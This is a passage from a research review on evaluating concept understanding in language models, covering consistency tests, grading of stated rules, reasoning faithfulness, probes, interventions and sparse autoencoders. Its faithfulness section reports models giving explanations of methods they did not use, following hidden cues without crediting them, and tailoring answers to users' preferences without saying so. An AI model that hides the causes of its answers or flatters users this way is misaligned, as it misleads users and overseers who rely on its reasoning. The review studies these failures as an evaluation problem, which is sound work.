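Incoherence and self-grading also give very different pictures of the same models. Both scores in the table are doubled, and lower is better.

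| Model | Incoherence | Potemkin rate from self-grading |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.19 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| o3-mini | 0.03 | 0.66 |

Across the nine models, the correlation between the two scores is about −0.5. Nine models are too few to establish that the scores move in opposite directions, but the correlation gives no evidence that they measure the same property. One possible reason is that self-grading depends heavily on spotting small errors. Gemini 2.0 Flash could have gotten its score of 0.86 by accepting nearly everything, including the altered answers, and the published scores don't separate accepted altered answers from rejected original ones.

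### Twelve tests of the same concept

Mancoridis and Hitzig extended the approach to 10 models, 491 concepts and 3,951 test instances. They took questions from five benchmarks, including sets of medical and financial questions, and asked each model to name the concept that a question relied on. The model then produced something that used the concept and judged its own work in a separate prompt. The 12 tests belong to three families:

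- **Altered questions.** The model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that a different option is correct, then answers it. In one version, the new correct option is "none of the above".
- **Explanations.** The model answers a question with reasoning that is correct, wrong or incomplete, as instructed, and then judges whether the reasoning fits that description.
- **Examples and properties.** The model writes examples, non-examples or lists of properties, then checks them.

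The researchers corrected the results for guessing the way agreement scores are corrected, using (p − p₀) / (1 − p₀), where p is the share of instances on which the model agreed with itself and p₀ is the share expected from guessing. When models had to give a correct answer with incomplete reasoning, they later called the reasoning incomplete 46% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the corrected score is (0.46 − 0.50) / 0.50 = −0.08. On a question with five options, where guessing would give 20%, the same 46% would give (0.46 − 0.20) / 0.80, or about 0.33.

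| What the model had to produce | Agreement | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| A valid example | 94% | 0.89 |
| An invalid example | 83% | 0.67 |
| A list of examples | 80% | 0.60 |
| A right answer with wrong reasoning | 79% | 0.58 |
| A right answer with incomplete reasoning | 46% | −0.08 |

The results were fairly repeatable. When the researchers ran 200 instances five times each, an average of 92.3% of the runs agreed with the most common result. However, models differed widely, which the averages don't show. When Mistral Large judged its own deliberately invalid examples, it called them valid 72% of the time.

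A more serious problem, which the correction for guessing doesn't remove, is that the consistent answer is "yes" in all ten tests that end with a yes-or-no question. For instance, after writing an invalid example, the model has to say whether the text is an invalid example. A model that answers "yes" to everything would get a perfect corrected score of 1 on all ten. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they need to separate this tendency from real consistency. One way would be to randomize the question, as Li and colleagues did.

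### Consistency and medical mistakes

A company building a system that reviews its own work might choose the most self-consistent model. Mancoridis and Hitzig tested whether more self-consistent models are also more reliable, using mistakes that Proniakin, Fajardo and colleagues collected in *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025).

Proniakin and colleagues had one model play a patient and another a doctor, while other models looked for mistakes in the doctor's advice. In one conversation, the doctor suggested an antidepressant to a patient taking ibuprofen and said there were no major interactions, although the combination can cause stomach or gut bleeding. The researchers turned the mistakes into short scenarios, and medical experts confirmed 211 of the 299 they reviewed. GPT-5.2 handled 53% of the confirmed scenarios correctly, GPT-4o 15% and Mistral Large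 13%.

Mancoridis and Hitzig matched these mistakes with 49 medical concepts, such as seizures and high blood pressure. After adjusting for each model's score on medical exam questions, they found that models that used a concept more consistently repeated more of the mistakes connected with it. In their fitted equation, a 0.2 increase in consistency multiplies the odds of repeating a mistake by about 1.25, which would raise a 60% risk to 65%. They call this the consistency dilemma because consistency makes a model easier to use in automated systems but was associated with more mistakes.

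The association appears only between models. Within a single model, the concepts it used most consistently were not the ones on which it made the most mistakes (p = 0.66). The 440 pairs of models and concepts therefore amount to a comparison of about nine models, which differ in many other ways. For example, a tendency to answer "yes" could raise a model's consistency score and also make it agree too readily with a patient's account.

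The result also depends heavily on the test of incomplete reasoning. Without it, the association falls by almost half and is no longer statistically significant once the analysis allows for similarities within each model (p = 0.24). A strong model asked for incomplete reasoning may give a good enough explanation anyway and then reasonably deny that anything is missing, which counts as inconsistent. That fits the finding that less consistent models made fewer medical mistakes. The researchers' comparison of these failures to medical answers that leave out urgent warnings fits it less well, because it suggests that less consistent models would make more mistakes.

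The choice of scenarios also makes the results less certain. Proniakin and colleagues kept a scenario only if Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5 had made the mistake, which puts those two models at a disadvantage. The study gives good reason not to assume that consistent models are safer, but it is weak evidence that consistency makes them more dangerous.

### What agreement can and cannot rule out

Repeated contradictions on clear questions are evidence that a model doesn't apply a stable concept. If its answers agree, that is evidence that it applies a stable rule, but the rule can be wrong. For example, a model that applies the rule that haiku have lines of five, eight and five syllables will write such poems, later label them as haiku and get a perfect incoherence score of 0.

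Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model is equally likely to have the correct rule for haiku, a stable wrong rule, or no stable rule. It passes 95% of consistency checks if it has either stable rule and 60% if it has none. If it passes ten independent checks in a row, the probability that it has no stable rule falls to about 0.5%, but the correct rule and the wrong one are still equally likely, at just under 50% each. If it fails four of the ten, the probability that it has no stable rule rises to 99%.

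Stable errors are common. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, asked models science and trivia questions, then sampled 15 further answers to each question a model got wrong. They called an error self-consistent if all the answers had the same meaning. Across nine sizes of Qwen and Llama models, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly. As models improve, this kind of check may therefore miss a growing share of their remaining errors.

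Tan and colleagues also tested a method that treats variation in a model's answers as a sign of error. They measured how often it ranked a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one, so guessing would score 0.5. For Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions, the method scored 0.88 on inconsistent errors and 0.46 on self-consistent ones.

A tester can also make a model more consistent without changing what it knows. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined 11 models that graded essays. The randomness setting, which the researchers chose, accounted for 38% to 100% of the variation between repeated grades. Lowering this setting makes the grades more repeatable but doesn't make a harsh model grade less harshly.

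Asking a different model catches some of the errors that a model makes consistently. When Qwen2.5-14B consistently gave the same wrong answer, Llama 3.1 70B also gave that answer consistently only 9.6% of the time. But these were factual questions, and Mancoridis and Hitzig cite other studies in which leading models often made the same mistakes.

Adding a few human labels can give better evidence than consistency checks alone about whether a model has the correct rule. In the haiku example, suppose the model has passed all ten consistency checks, which needed no labels. The tester then asks it one question that does need a label, whether a poem with lines of five, eight and five syllables is a haiku. A model with the correct rule rejects the poem 95% of the time, and one with the wrong rule rejects it only 5% of the time. If the model rejects the poem, the probability that it has the correct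 rule rises from about 50% to about 95%.

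## Reading the reasoning a model writes

A model that says a poem with lines of five, eight and five syllables isn't a haiku has given the right answer, but it may have rejected the poem because the lines don't rhyme. A tester can check by asking for the reason too and grading both. The reason can be a general rule, such as the definition of a haiku, or an argument about the particular poem, such as a syllable count for each line.

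Suppose the tester asks whether this faulty version of the rain poem is a haiku. The reply can turn out in four ways:

| | Sound rule | Unsound rule |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | "No, the middle line has eight syllables" | "No, the lines don't rhyme" |
| Wrong answer | "Yes, the lines have five, seven and five syllables" | "Yes, it has three lines" |

A right answer with a sound rule is the best evidence that the model has the concept. A right answer with an unsound rule suggests a shortcut or a lucky guess, so scoring the answer alone could produce a false positive. The model that miscounts the middle line used the correct rule, so failing it could be a false negative. A wrong answer with an unsound rule is evidence that the model lacks the concept, and the rule suggests which misconception to test next.

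Graders also have to decide whether to check every step or only the rule, because the reply with the miscount would pass only if they ignored the steps.

### Right answers from unintended rules

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), from Melanie Mitchell's group, gave models 480 ConceptARC grid puzzles built around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", and graded the rules the models stated. They classed a rule as intended if it used the concept the puzzle was designed to test, unintended if it fit all the worked examples in some other way, and incorrect if it didn't fit them.

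In one puzzle, the solver has to pick out the middle color. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a rule that finds the least frequent color numbers, sorts them and returns the second smallest. The rule fits the examples and gave the right grid, but it ignores where the colors are.

The table combines the published percentages into the four outcomes, each as a share of all 480 puzzles. "Other rule" includes unintended rules, incorrect rules, and the few the team couldn't classify.

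| Model and puzzle format | Right grid, intended rule | Right grid, other rule | Wrong grid, intended rule | Wrong grid, other rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, numbers | 55% | 21% | 2% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, numbers | 44% | 11% | 13% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, numbers | 44% | 17% | 2% | 37% |
| o3, pictures | 20% | 9% | 20% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, pictures | 5% | 1% | 19% | 75% |

When o3 received the grids as numbers, about 27% of its correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% for people, or 9% excluding the rules that nobody could classify. However, the people saw pictures, and nobody has tested whether they would use similar shortcuts if they saw only numbers.

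Given the puzzles as pictures, o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of them but produced the right grid for only 29%. About half of its answers to the picture puzzles contained a visual error, such as the wrong grid size. When the puzzles were given as numbers, Claude wrote some correct grids in a layout other than the one requested. Accepting them would have raised its accuracy from 55% to 59%.

Classifying the rules that models state takes judgment. When four members of the team independently classified 192 rules, their average kappa was 0.70. Each model also attempted 48 of the puzzles three times, and its rules fell into the same class all three times for just over half of the puzzles. A stated rule therefore describes one attempt better than it describes the model.

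Adding test grids can expose some unintended rules without anyone having to read them. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) introduced 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best of the newer open models it tested got 63% of the grids right, but every model solved all ten grids on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. A rule that works only for some grids would produce this pattern, but so would occasional mistakes in copying a large grid. Extra grids also fail to expose some shortcuts. In one of the original puzzles, Claude identified the bottom shape in a stack as the one that filled the least of its bounding box, and this rule gave the right answer for every test grid.

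### Right answers to physics questions

Results from physics look very different. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answer 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam in numbered steps, which produced 237 solutions. They then looked for the first false step in each solution, the earliest one to make a false claim about the problem, the physics or mathematics, or the solution's own earlier reasoning. Trying an approach and dropping it does not count as an error, but a false claim made along the way does, even if the model later corrects it.

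Of the 237 solutions, 130 reached the right answer without error, 83 reached a wrong answer, and 24 reached the right answer despite an error. In eight of those 24, the model made the error in a side branch or repaired it. In another seven, the error was in a supplementary claim, and in seven more it was a calculation slip that didn't affect the result. The argument for the answer failed in only the remaining two.

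One of these two questions asked, in part, whether a mute on a violin's bridge raises or lowers the frequency of a resonance. The model's reasoning relied on a fall in the resonance's amplitude instead. Its answer, "down", was right because the mute's added mass also lowers the frequency. The other question required counting the values below 14 in a set. The model wrongly concluded that two of the values were identical, but its count was still correct because both, at about 11.79 and 11.85, are below 14.

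The counts depend on uncertain labels. Physicists labeled 174 of the solutions, and two language models debated all of them. The two methods agreed on whether a solution contained an error 79% of the time, and the lead author had to settle the label for 16 of the 24. The labelers also knew the right answer, which may have led them to overlook subtle errors in solutions that reached it.

In the physics study, 2 of the 154 right answers (1.3%) had failed arguments, compared with 27% for o3, but the two studies define failure differently. Most of the o3 rules counted as unsound fitted every worked example but were not the intended rules. In the physics study, an unusual but valid derivation does not count as a failure. If only rules that contradict the examples count as failures, o3's figure drops to about 6%.

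The tasks also differ. Many rules can fit a few example grids, and some puzzles have so few plausible outputs that a wrong rule will often produce the right one. Yeadon and colleagues excluded multiple-choice questions and those that needed only recall, so a bad argument was unlikely to lead to the exact answer. They also tested newer models, and we can't tell from the two studies how much of the remaining difference this explains.

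Whether a sound argument can accompany a wrong answer also depends on how a study defines an error. In the physics study it can't, because a wrong final answer is itself a false claim and so counts as an error. The answer key still has to be right, and the researchers corrected its answers to 14 of the 79 questions.

### Repairs without a diagnosis

A model can also fix a problem without knowing its cause. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models simulated organisms with 20 invented genes and one hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity. A model could run a limited number of experiments. It then had to name the fault before trying any repair, so it couldn't adjust its diagnosis to fit a repair that worked.

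Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both repaired all 20 organisms in the main comparison, but Opus scored only 55% on diagnosis and Sonnet 35%. With so few organisms, the margins of error on the diagnosis scores are more than 20 points, but all seven models did better at repair than at diagnosis.

A repair can succeed by changing a gene further down the chain, which cancels the effect of the fault. A simple program that blocked each gene once and added up the effects scored 70% on repair and 10% on diagnosis. A successful repair was therefore weak evidence that a model had found the cause.

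The models usually had the evidence they needed. In a larger set of organisms where experiments could separate competing causes, the models ran at least one such experiment in 91% of sessions, but named the right fault in only 30% of those sessions. To find out why, Gogleva and colleagues gave the models complete experimental records and two possible causes to choose between. When the record also listed the result expected under each cause, the models chose correctly 88% to 100% of the time. Without those predictions, they chose correctly 51% to 74% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

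Working out what each possible fault in an organism would do requires a general understanding of cause and effect, even though the organism's actual fault is a single fact rather than a concept. The models had difficulty working out these effects, and scoring only their repairs would have hidden that.

### Whether the written reasoning produced the answer

Grading an argument shows whether the text is sound, but the model may have reached its answer in another way. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what led to the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides faithfulness into four conditions. The written steps must matter to the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on them, they must include every critical cause, and the reasoning should meet accepted standards such as logic. The paper applies the last condition loosely, because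 a faithful account of bad reasoning will contain bad reasoning.

In one experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Its activations showed a mixture of calculation and something like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the school method of adding digits and carrying. A tester who graded this explanation would have credited the model with a method it had not used.

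The same could have happened with ConceptARC, because the models stated each rule in their final reply, after a separate stretch of reasoning. This is possible even though their grids matched their stated rules in 92% to 98% of the puzzles given as numbers.

One way to test faithfulness is to plant a cue that changes the answer and check whether the explanation mentions it. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) added a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. With this sentence, three small models chose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When asked afterwards why they had chosen that option, three of the four models tested attributed the answer to the expert in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4%.

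Reasoning written before the answer mentions cues more often. Barez and colleagues cite rates of about 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, both from early 2025. But a model can mention a cue without stating that it is acting on it. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, counted only statements of an intention to tailor the answer. They gave 15 open models opinion questions along with signs of what the user would prefer, such as a liberal or conservative answer. They then measured how often an answer followed the preference without the reasoning stating this intention:

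unstated influence = F × (1 − V)

F is the share of answers that follow the preference, and V is the share of those answers whose reasoning states the intention. If half of a model's answers follow the preference and the reasoning states the intention in 60% of those, the result is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.20.

All 15 models stated the intention less often when they had to infer the preference from material such as emails than when a summary stated it directly. The rate was also 8 to 77 percentage points lower when the cue came from a software tool than when it was in the user's message. A second model judge found more such statements for every model, so the direction of these differences is more certain than the rates. Some answers may have matched the preference by coincidence, which would make the reasoning look less faithful than it was.

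Reasoning that leaves out a cue can still be accurate in other respects. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) found that the cue test classed at least 80% of explanations as unfaithful. They then replaced the written reasoning in those cases with an ellipsis. For one model and one type of cue, the answer changed 60% of the time, so the reasoning had often contributed to it.

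They also sampled several explanations for each question. When the hint was attributed to a professor, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. They take this as a sign that single explanations are often incomplete rather than unfaithful. But a tester usually reads only one explanation, and a model that mentioned the hint only 13% of the time would reach about 90% over 16 independent attempts.

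A more direct test is to remove internal features and measure the effect on the answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, identified features that were active both when a model answered directly and when it answered after reasoning. Removing these shared features lowered the probability of the answer far more than removing random ones. But the amount of overlap predicted the size of this effect poorly, since cases with above-average overlap were only 8% more likely than usual to show an above-average effect. Some of the influential features also did not correspond to anything in the written reasoning. The study covered five small models, with at most 9 billion parameters each.

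The best evidence in favor of explanations comes from using them to predict other answers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar questions, such as whether two patients who differ in age have heart disease. Other models saw the answer to one question and predicted the answer to the other, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

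gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain was between 11% and 37%, and the model's own explanations helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer.

However, 5% to 15% of the explanations misled all five predicting models. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether to let a car go straight and kill four men or make it swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight, and its explanation was based on the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

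Testers can rarely look up how faithful a given model's reasoning is. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI report some results, but they use different methods.

### What a sound argument adds

A sound argument adds more to a right answer when a model without the concept is less likely to write one. In the earlier example, 60% of models without the concept pass the test, and a model that passes has a 61% probability of having the concept. Suppose that 95% of the passing models with the concept also give a sound argument. If only 30% of the passing models without it do, a sound argument raises the probability to 83%. If 90% of them do, because they have memorized the definition, the probability rises only to 63%.

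The tester should therefore ask for something more specific than the definition, such as the number of syllables in each line of a new poem. If the model writes that the middle line has eight syllables, the tester can change "eight" to "seven" and let the model continue. If the answer then changes from "no" to "yes", it depended on the written count. If it doesn't change, the model may be relying on a shortcut, or it may have counted again without writing the result down. Barez and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a model gives the longest side of a triangle as 16 and later uses the correct value, 13, without mentioning the correction.

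A model that states the right rule in one task may not follow it in another. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) had five models write the rules of grid puzzles as computer programs, which software could grade. The models also did other tasks with the same puzzles, such as judging whether new examples followed the rule. When a model's program was correct but its answer on one of three other tasks was wrong, that answer agreed with the program only 21% of the time, so following the program would have prevented most of these mistakes. But each task started in a new conversation, so the model had to work out the rule again and may have arrived at a different one. A correct program is therefore good evidence that the model could find the rule once, but much weaker evidence that it would find it again.

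## Looking for the concept inside the model

A model's answers and written reasoning can't show whether it used a concept to produce those answers. Very different internal processes can produce the same answers, and a model can describe a method it didn't use. Researchers with access to the model's activations can look for the concept there.

To show that a model represents a concept, researchers need two kinds of evidence. They must be able to recover information about the concept from the model's activations, and changing that information must change the model's answers as predicted. Suppose a model correctly says that the poem about rain on a tin roof is a haiku. If it represents the syllable rule, some pattern in its activations should differ between this poem and the version with eight syllables in the middle line. Replacing the first poem's pattern with the second's should change the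 answer from "yes" to "no" without affecting answers to unrelated questions, such as which animal the poem mentions.

### Reading activations with a probe

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a given piece of information from a model's activations. To build one for haiku, a tester runs the model on several hundred labeled poems and records the activations at one layer, which is one stage of the model's computation. Each recording is a list of numbers, x. A linear probe learns a list of weights, w, and a constant, b, and calculates

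w · x + b

If the result is positive, the probe classifies the poem as a haiku. The tester then measures how often the probe is right about poems it wasn't trained on.

The labeled examples have to isolate the concept. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that a probe trained to detect politicians may learn to detect people, or politics, unless the negative examples rule this out. A haiku probe trained on haiku and sonnets could likewise learn to detect the number of lines.

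A probe may also learn the task on its own instead of relying on information in the activations, for example by memorizing which label goes with each word. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to detect this. The tester gives each word an arbitrary label and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. Suppose a probe predicts words' grammatical categories with 95% accuracy. If the probe trained on arbitrary labels reaches 92%, most of the first probe's success could come from memorizing words. If it reaches only 60%, the activations probably contain information about grammar.

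Random guessing is often too weak a baseline for judging a probe. In *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development*, Lam-Muir (2026) trained a small model to follow chains of relations between invented entities, then used probes to predict the final answer from the model's activations on questions it didn't yet answer correctly. With 40 possible answers, guessing would get 2.5% right. When the questions were worded like English sentences, the probe got 5.6%, more than twice the chance rate. But a baseline that used only how common each answer was got 4.8%, so answer frequency accounts for most of the probe's advantage over guessing. When the questions used symbols, the probe got 10.2% and the baseline 4.6%, which is better evidence that the activations contained information about the answer.

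A common mistake with probes is to assume that the model uses any information a probe can read from it. A model might encode the number of letters in a poem, for example, without using that number to decide whether the poem is a haiku.

A failed probe can mislead too. Beckmann and Queloz describe a language model trained on moves from the board game Othello. Researchers first trained linear probes to read whether each square was empty, black or white. These probes made many errors, although more complex, nonlinear probes were wrong as little as 1.7% of the time. A second team then trained linear probes to read whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and these read the board almost perfectly. The model predicts moves for both players, so recording discs this way makes sense. Someone who stopped after the first linear probes might have concluded that the model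 had no simple representation of the board.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that a single flat boundary, which is all a linear probe has, can't separate examples of a concept from non-examples if the regions they span overlap. This is another way a probe can miss a concept, and it applies to the haiku rule. Suppose a model's activations simply recorded the syllables in each line, so that a haiku was the point (5, 7, 5). This point is halfway between (5, 6, 5) and (5, 8, 5), which aren't haiku. A linear probe's score for the haiku would be the average of its scores for the other two, so it couldn't be positive if both of those were negative. The probe would fail even though the model had counted every syllable correctly, but separate probes for the three counts would succeed.

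### Changing the activations

An intervention is a deliberate change to a model's activations to test whether the model's answer changes as predicted. In one well-known intervention, researchers at Anthropic took a pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active when the text was about the Golden Gate Bridge and fixed it at ten times its normal maximum. When they asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge. The pattern clearly influences what the model writes, but the model never reaches such an extreme state by itself, so this is weak evidence about what the pattern does in an ordinary conversation.

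An interchange intervention copies activations from one run of the model into another, which keeps the model closer to normal operation. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from RAVEL, a test that uses facts about cities. One prompt asks which country Paris is in, and another asks the same about Tokyo. The researcher takes the part of the activations that seems to carry the country from the Tokyo run and copies it into the Paris run. If this is the right part, the model's output should now place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. If the output gives Japanese, the researcher has copied more than the country.

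The same check works for haiku. A tester could copy the information about the middle line from the faulty version of the rain poem into the run on the original. If the model now answers "no" but can no longer report that the poem mentions a dog, the intervention has probably damaged its processing of the poem in general.

Side effects like this are the typical source of error in interventions. The copied numbers may put the model in a state that no real text would produce, or they may change the answer through an unrelated process. Researchers therefore repeat the intervention with the wrong information, such as activations from a randomly chosen poem, and count only the effect beyond that of this control.

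The Othello model passed a test of this kind. When researchers changed the color of a disc in the model's internal record of the board, it proposed moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one. This showed that the model was using the record to choose its moves, which a probe alone couldn't have done.

### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and targeted interventions require the researcher to decide in advance which concept to look for. A sparse autoencoder instead breaks activations down into patterns, called features, that people can try to name afterwards. It addresses superposition, in which a model seems to store more features in a layer than the layer has neurons, so each neuron takes part in many features and is hard to interpret by itself.

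The autoencoder is a separate network that turns the activations x into a longer list of feature strengths a, then uses that list to rebuild the activations as x̂. One common type learns by minimizing

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |aᵢ|

The first term is the error in rebuilding the activations. The second, weighted by λ, penalizes using many features at once. Researchers then name each feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. In Claude 3 Sonnet, this method found millions of features, including one for transport infrastructure that responded to trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes.

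But a concept doesn't always match a single feature. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, describe several ways this match can fail. An autoencoder may split one concept among several features. A general feature may also stay inactive in cases that a more specialized one covers, so a haiku feature might not respond to haiku about frogs if another feature already does. Failing to find a haiku feature therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the concept.

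A feature that matches a concept in a labeled collection may only be correlated with it. Klotz and colleagues tested for this in image models, using pairs of artificial images that differed in one attribute, such as whether a bird's belly was striped. The features of larger autoencoders matched the human labels better but tended to respond less reliably when the labeled attribute changed.

Even a well-named feature may not have a predictable effect. Hoang and colleagues removed features of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, one at a time in many different contexts. Few features changed the output in the same direction every time. The effects were more orderly for features tied to facts, such as which country a city is in, than for features involved in operations such as copying a word or following a rule given in the prompt. Checking a poem against a syllable rule is more like those operations,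 so a feature for it might be especially hard to interpret from its effects.

The features found also depend partly on the choice of autoencoder. Hoang and colleagues used three autoencoders of the same size, on the same layer of the same model, to find the features that encode which country a city is in. The selection procedure picked 12,900 features from one autoencoder and 2,828 from another. The list of features therefore can't be treated as a direct inventory of the model's concepts.

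### BOUNDED-RS and its four verdicts

Researchers often combine probes and interventions, but they rarely state in advance which results would justify which claim. *A Bounded Evaluation Protocol for Representational Systematicity* (Cao and Wang, 2026) presents BOUNDED-RS, a procedure that specifies this in advance and assigns one of four verdicts to a proposed explanation of a model's behavior.

| Verdict | Evidence | What the tester can claim |
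|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | The information is weakly or unreliably readable | These tests don't support the explanation |
| Present-only | The information is readable, but interventions don't show that the model uses it | The model carries the information |
| Causal-use | The information is readable, and interventions on it have the predicted effects | The model carries the information and uses it |
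| Undetermined | The evidence is incomplete or conflicting | Nothing stronger |

Cao and Wang tried the procedure on the concepts of agent and theme, roughly who acts and who is acted on. They trained T5-small, an early Google language model, to turn sentences into formulas such as "help(agent=freya, theme=kira)". They used 96 sets of seven sentences, varying one thing at a time within each set, for example by exchanging the two roles. The training sentences included passives and relative clauses, but never both in the same sentence. The model still got every held-out sentence right, including those with both.

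One possible explanation is that the model records which name fills which role. To test it, the researchers transferred this information between sentences, removed it, or inserted it from an easy sentence into a harder one with the same meaning. They compared each effect with that of the most effective control, such as transferring the wrong role. In one set of sentences, the transfer had an effect of 0.512 and the strongest control 0.181, for an advantage of 0.331. The procedure converts such results to a score between 0 and 1:

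score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(x − τ)/s))

Here x is the advantage, τ is the threshold and s sets how quickly the score rises. With a threshold of 0.245 and s = 0.05, an advantage of 0.331 gives a score of about 0.85, and an advantage exactly at the threshold gives 0.5. Cao and Wang had fixed these settings beforehand, using models built so that a particular verdict would be correct for each.

The procedure also requires that enough interventions leave the model in a realistic state and that enough individual sentences show the predicted effect. This set passed both checks and received the verdict Causal-use. The normally trained model received the same verdict overall, with an average advantage of 0.337 (95% interval 0.301 to 0.371).

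Another possible explanation was that the model spreads the information across a more complex structure, such as a relation between successive steps of its output. The researchers tested 36 candidates, and none passed. They report the idea as Unsupported within the space they searched, not as disproved. To check that their search could find such a structure, they built models that used a structure linking different steps, and the search found it every time.

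But this check covered only one of the three types of candidate. The other two types, which made up 24 of the 36 candidates, had failed an earlier screening, so none of them could pass the final test. The negative conclusion is therefore strongest for structures that link different steps.

Cao and Wang also compared their procedure with simpler rules on 41 cases in which they knew whether the model used the information. The model used it in seven of the 41.

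| Rule for crediting causal use | Wrongly credited | Correctly credited |
|---|---|---|
| A probe can read the information | 13 of 34 | 7 of 7 |
| An intervention has an effect, without further checks | 7 of 34 | 7 of 7 |
| Full BOUNDED-RS | 1 of 34 | 7 of 7 |

The probe rule credited 20 cases with causal use, but only seven (35%) of those verdicts were correct. BOUNDED-RS credited eight, seven of them correctly, but it returned no definite verdict in six of the 41 cases. Its error rate is also uncertain, since one error in 34 gives a 95% Wilson interval of about 0.5% to 15%, compared with 24% to 55% for the probe rule.

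The procedure is weakest at recognizing when a model carries information but doesn't use it. In separate tests on purpose-built models, it identified one of the two models that did this for the first explanation and one of the three for the second. It classified one of the models it missed as using the information, which is the mistake the procedure is meant to prevent.

Cao and Wang ran BOUNDED-RS only on T5-small and T5-base, which are both tiny by current standards, and nearly all the test sentences came from templates. The results support combining probes with controlled interventions, but they don't show how accurate the verdicts would be for a leading model that uses a concept such as haiku in ordinary text.

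### Stable representations and later answers

In *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model's internal state stays similar when the same question is worded or presented differently. Their benchmark, EpiStableBench, has 4,411 items (2,592 facts and 1,819 mathematics problems). They gave each item to 16 models in its original form and with changes to the wording, format, context or language.

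The researchers recorded each model's activations just before it began its answer. They then corrected for shifts that affected all items alike, such as the effect of asking in another language. What remained was the movement specific to each item. They divided this by the typical distance between two different items of the same kind, which gives D, and defined stability as

stability = 1 / (1 + D)

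A stability of 1 means that the state didn't move, and 0.5 means that it moved as far as the typical distance between two different items. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 0.41 on facts (a D of about 1.4), so changing the form of a question often moved the model's state further than the typical distance between two different facts. The model could still answer correctly, because many different internal states can lead to the same answer.

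Shi and colleagues then took the items that a model had answered correctly in their original form. They calculated how stable the model's internal representation of each item was across three of the four kinds of change and measured accuracy on the fourth, repeating this with each kind held out in turn. Qwen2.5-7B answered 83.8% of the changed items correctly when its representations were stable and 66.3% when they were unstable.

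This association doesn't show that stability causes correct answers. A well-known fact may appear so often in the training data that the model both represents it consistently and answers questions about it correctly. Adding stability to the model's output also did little to improve predictions of which items would later fail. For Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the score from 0.715 to 0.717, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Adding a second measure, of how well the distances between related items kept their order, raised the score to 0.733.

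A model's representations can also be stable when its answers are wrong, so stability can't replace an answer key, just as self-consistency can't. Gemma-3-1B had an average stability of 0.68 on the mathematics problems but got only 2.2% of them right, while Qwen2.5-32B had a stability of 0.57 and got 75.6% right.

The researchers also intervened on models that had received a question in a changed form, replacing the final internal state before the answer with the state from the original question. Doing this in the last quarter of the model's layers recovered the correct answer 87% of the time, compared with 7% when the state came from a different item of the same kind. Around the middle of the model, the figures were 38% and 36%. The late states carry information that affects the answer, but a state so close to the output may contain little more than the answer. The experiment doesn't show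 that making a representation more stable would make a model more accurate.

### The case that models understand

Beckmann and Queloz use findings about the internal workings of language models to argue that these models have forms of understanding. They start from the common philosophical idea that understanding something means grasping how things are connected. They distinguish three kinds of understanding by what the model connects.

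Conceptual understanding connects the different forms in which something appears. The main example is the Golden Gate Bridge feature, which responds to the bridge's name, to descriptions of it in several languages and to photographs, and reaches its highest values only for this bridge. Strengthening the feature also changes what the model writes. In these respects it works like a person's concept of the bridge, but the bridge is a single object, and a concept such as haiku also needs a rule for new cases.

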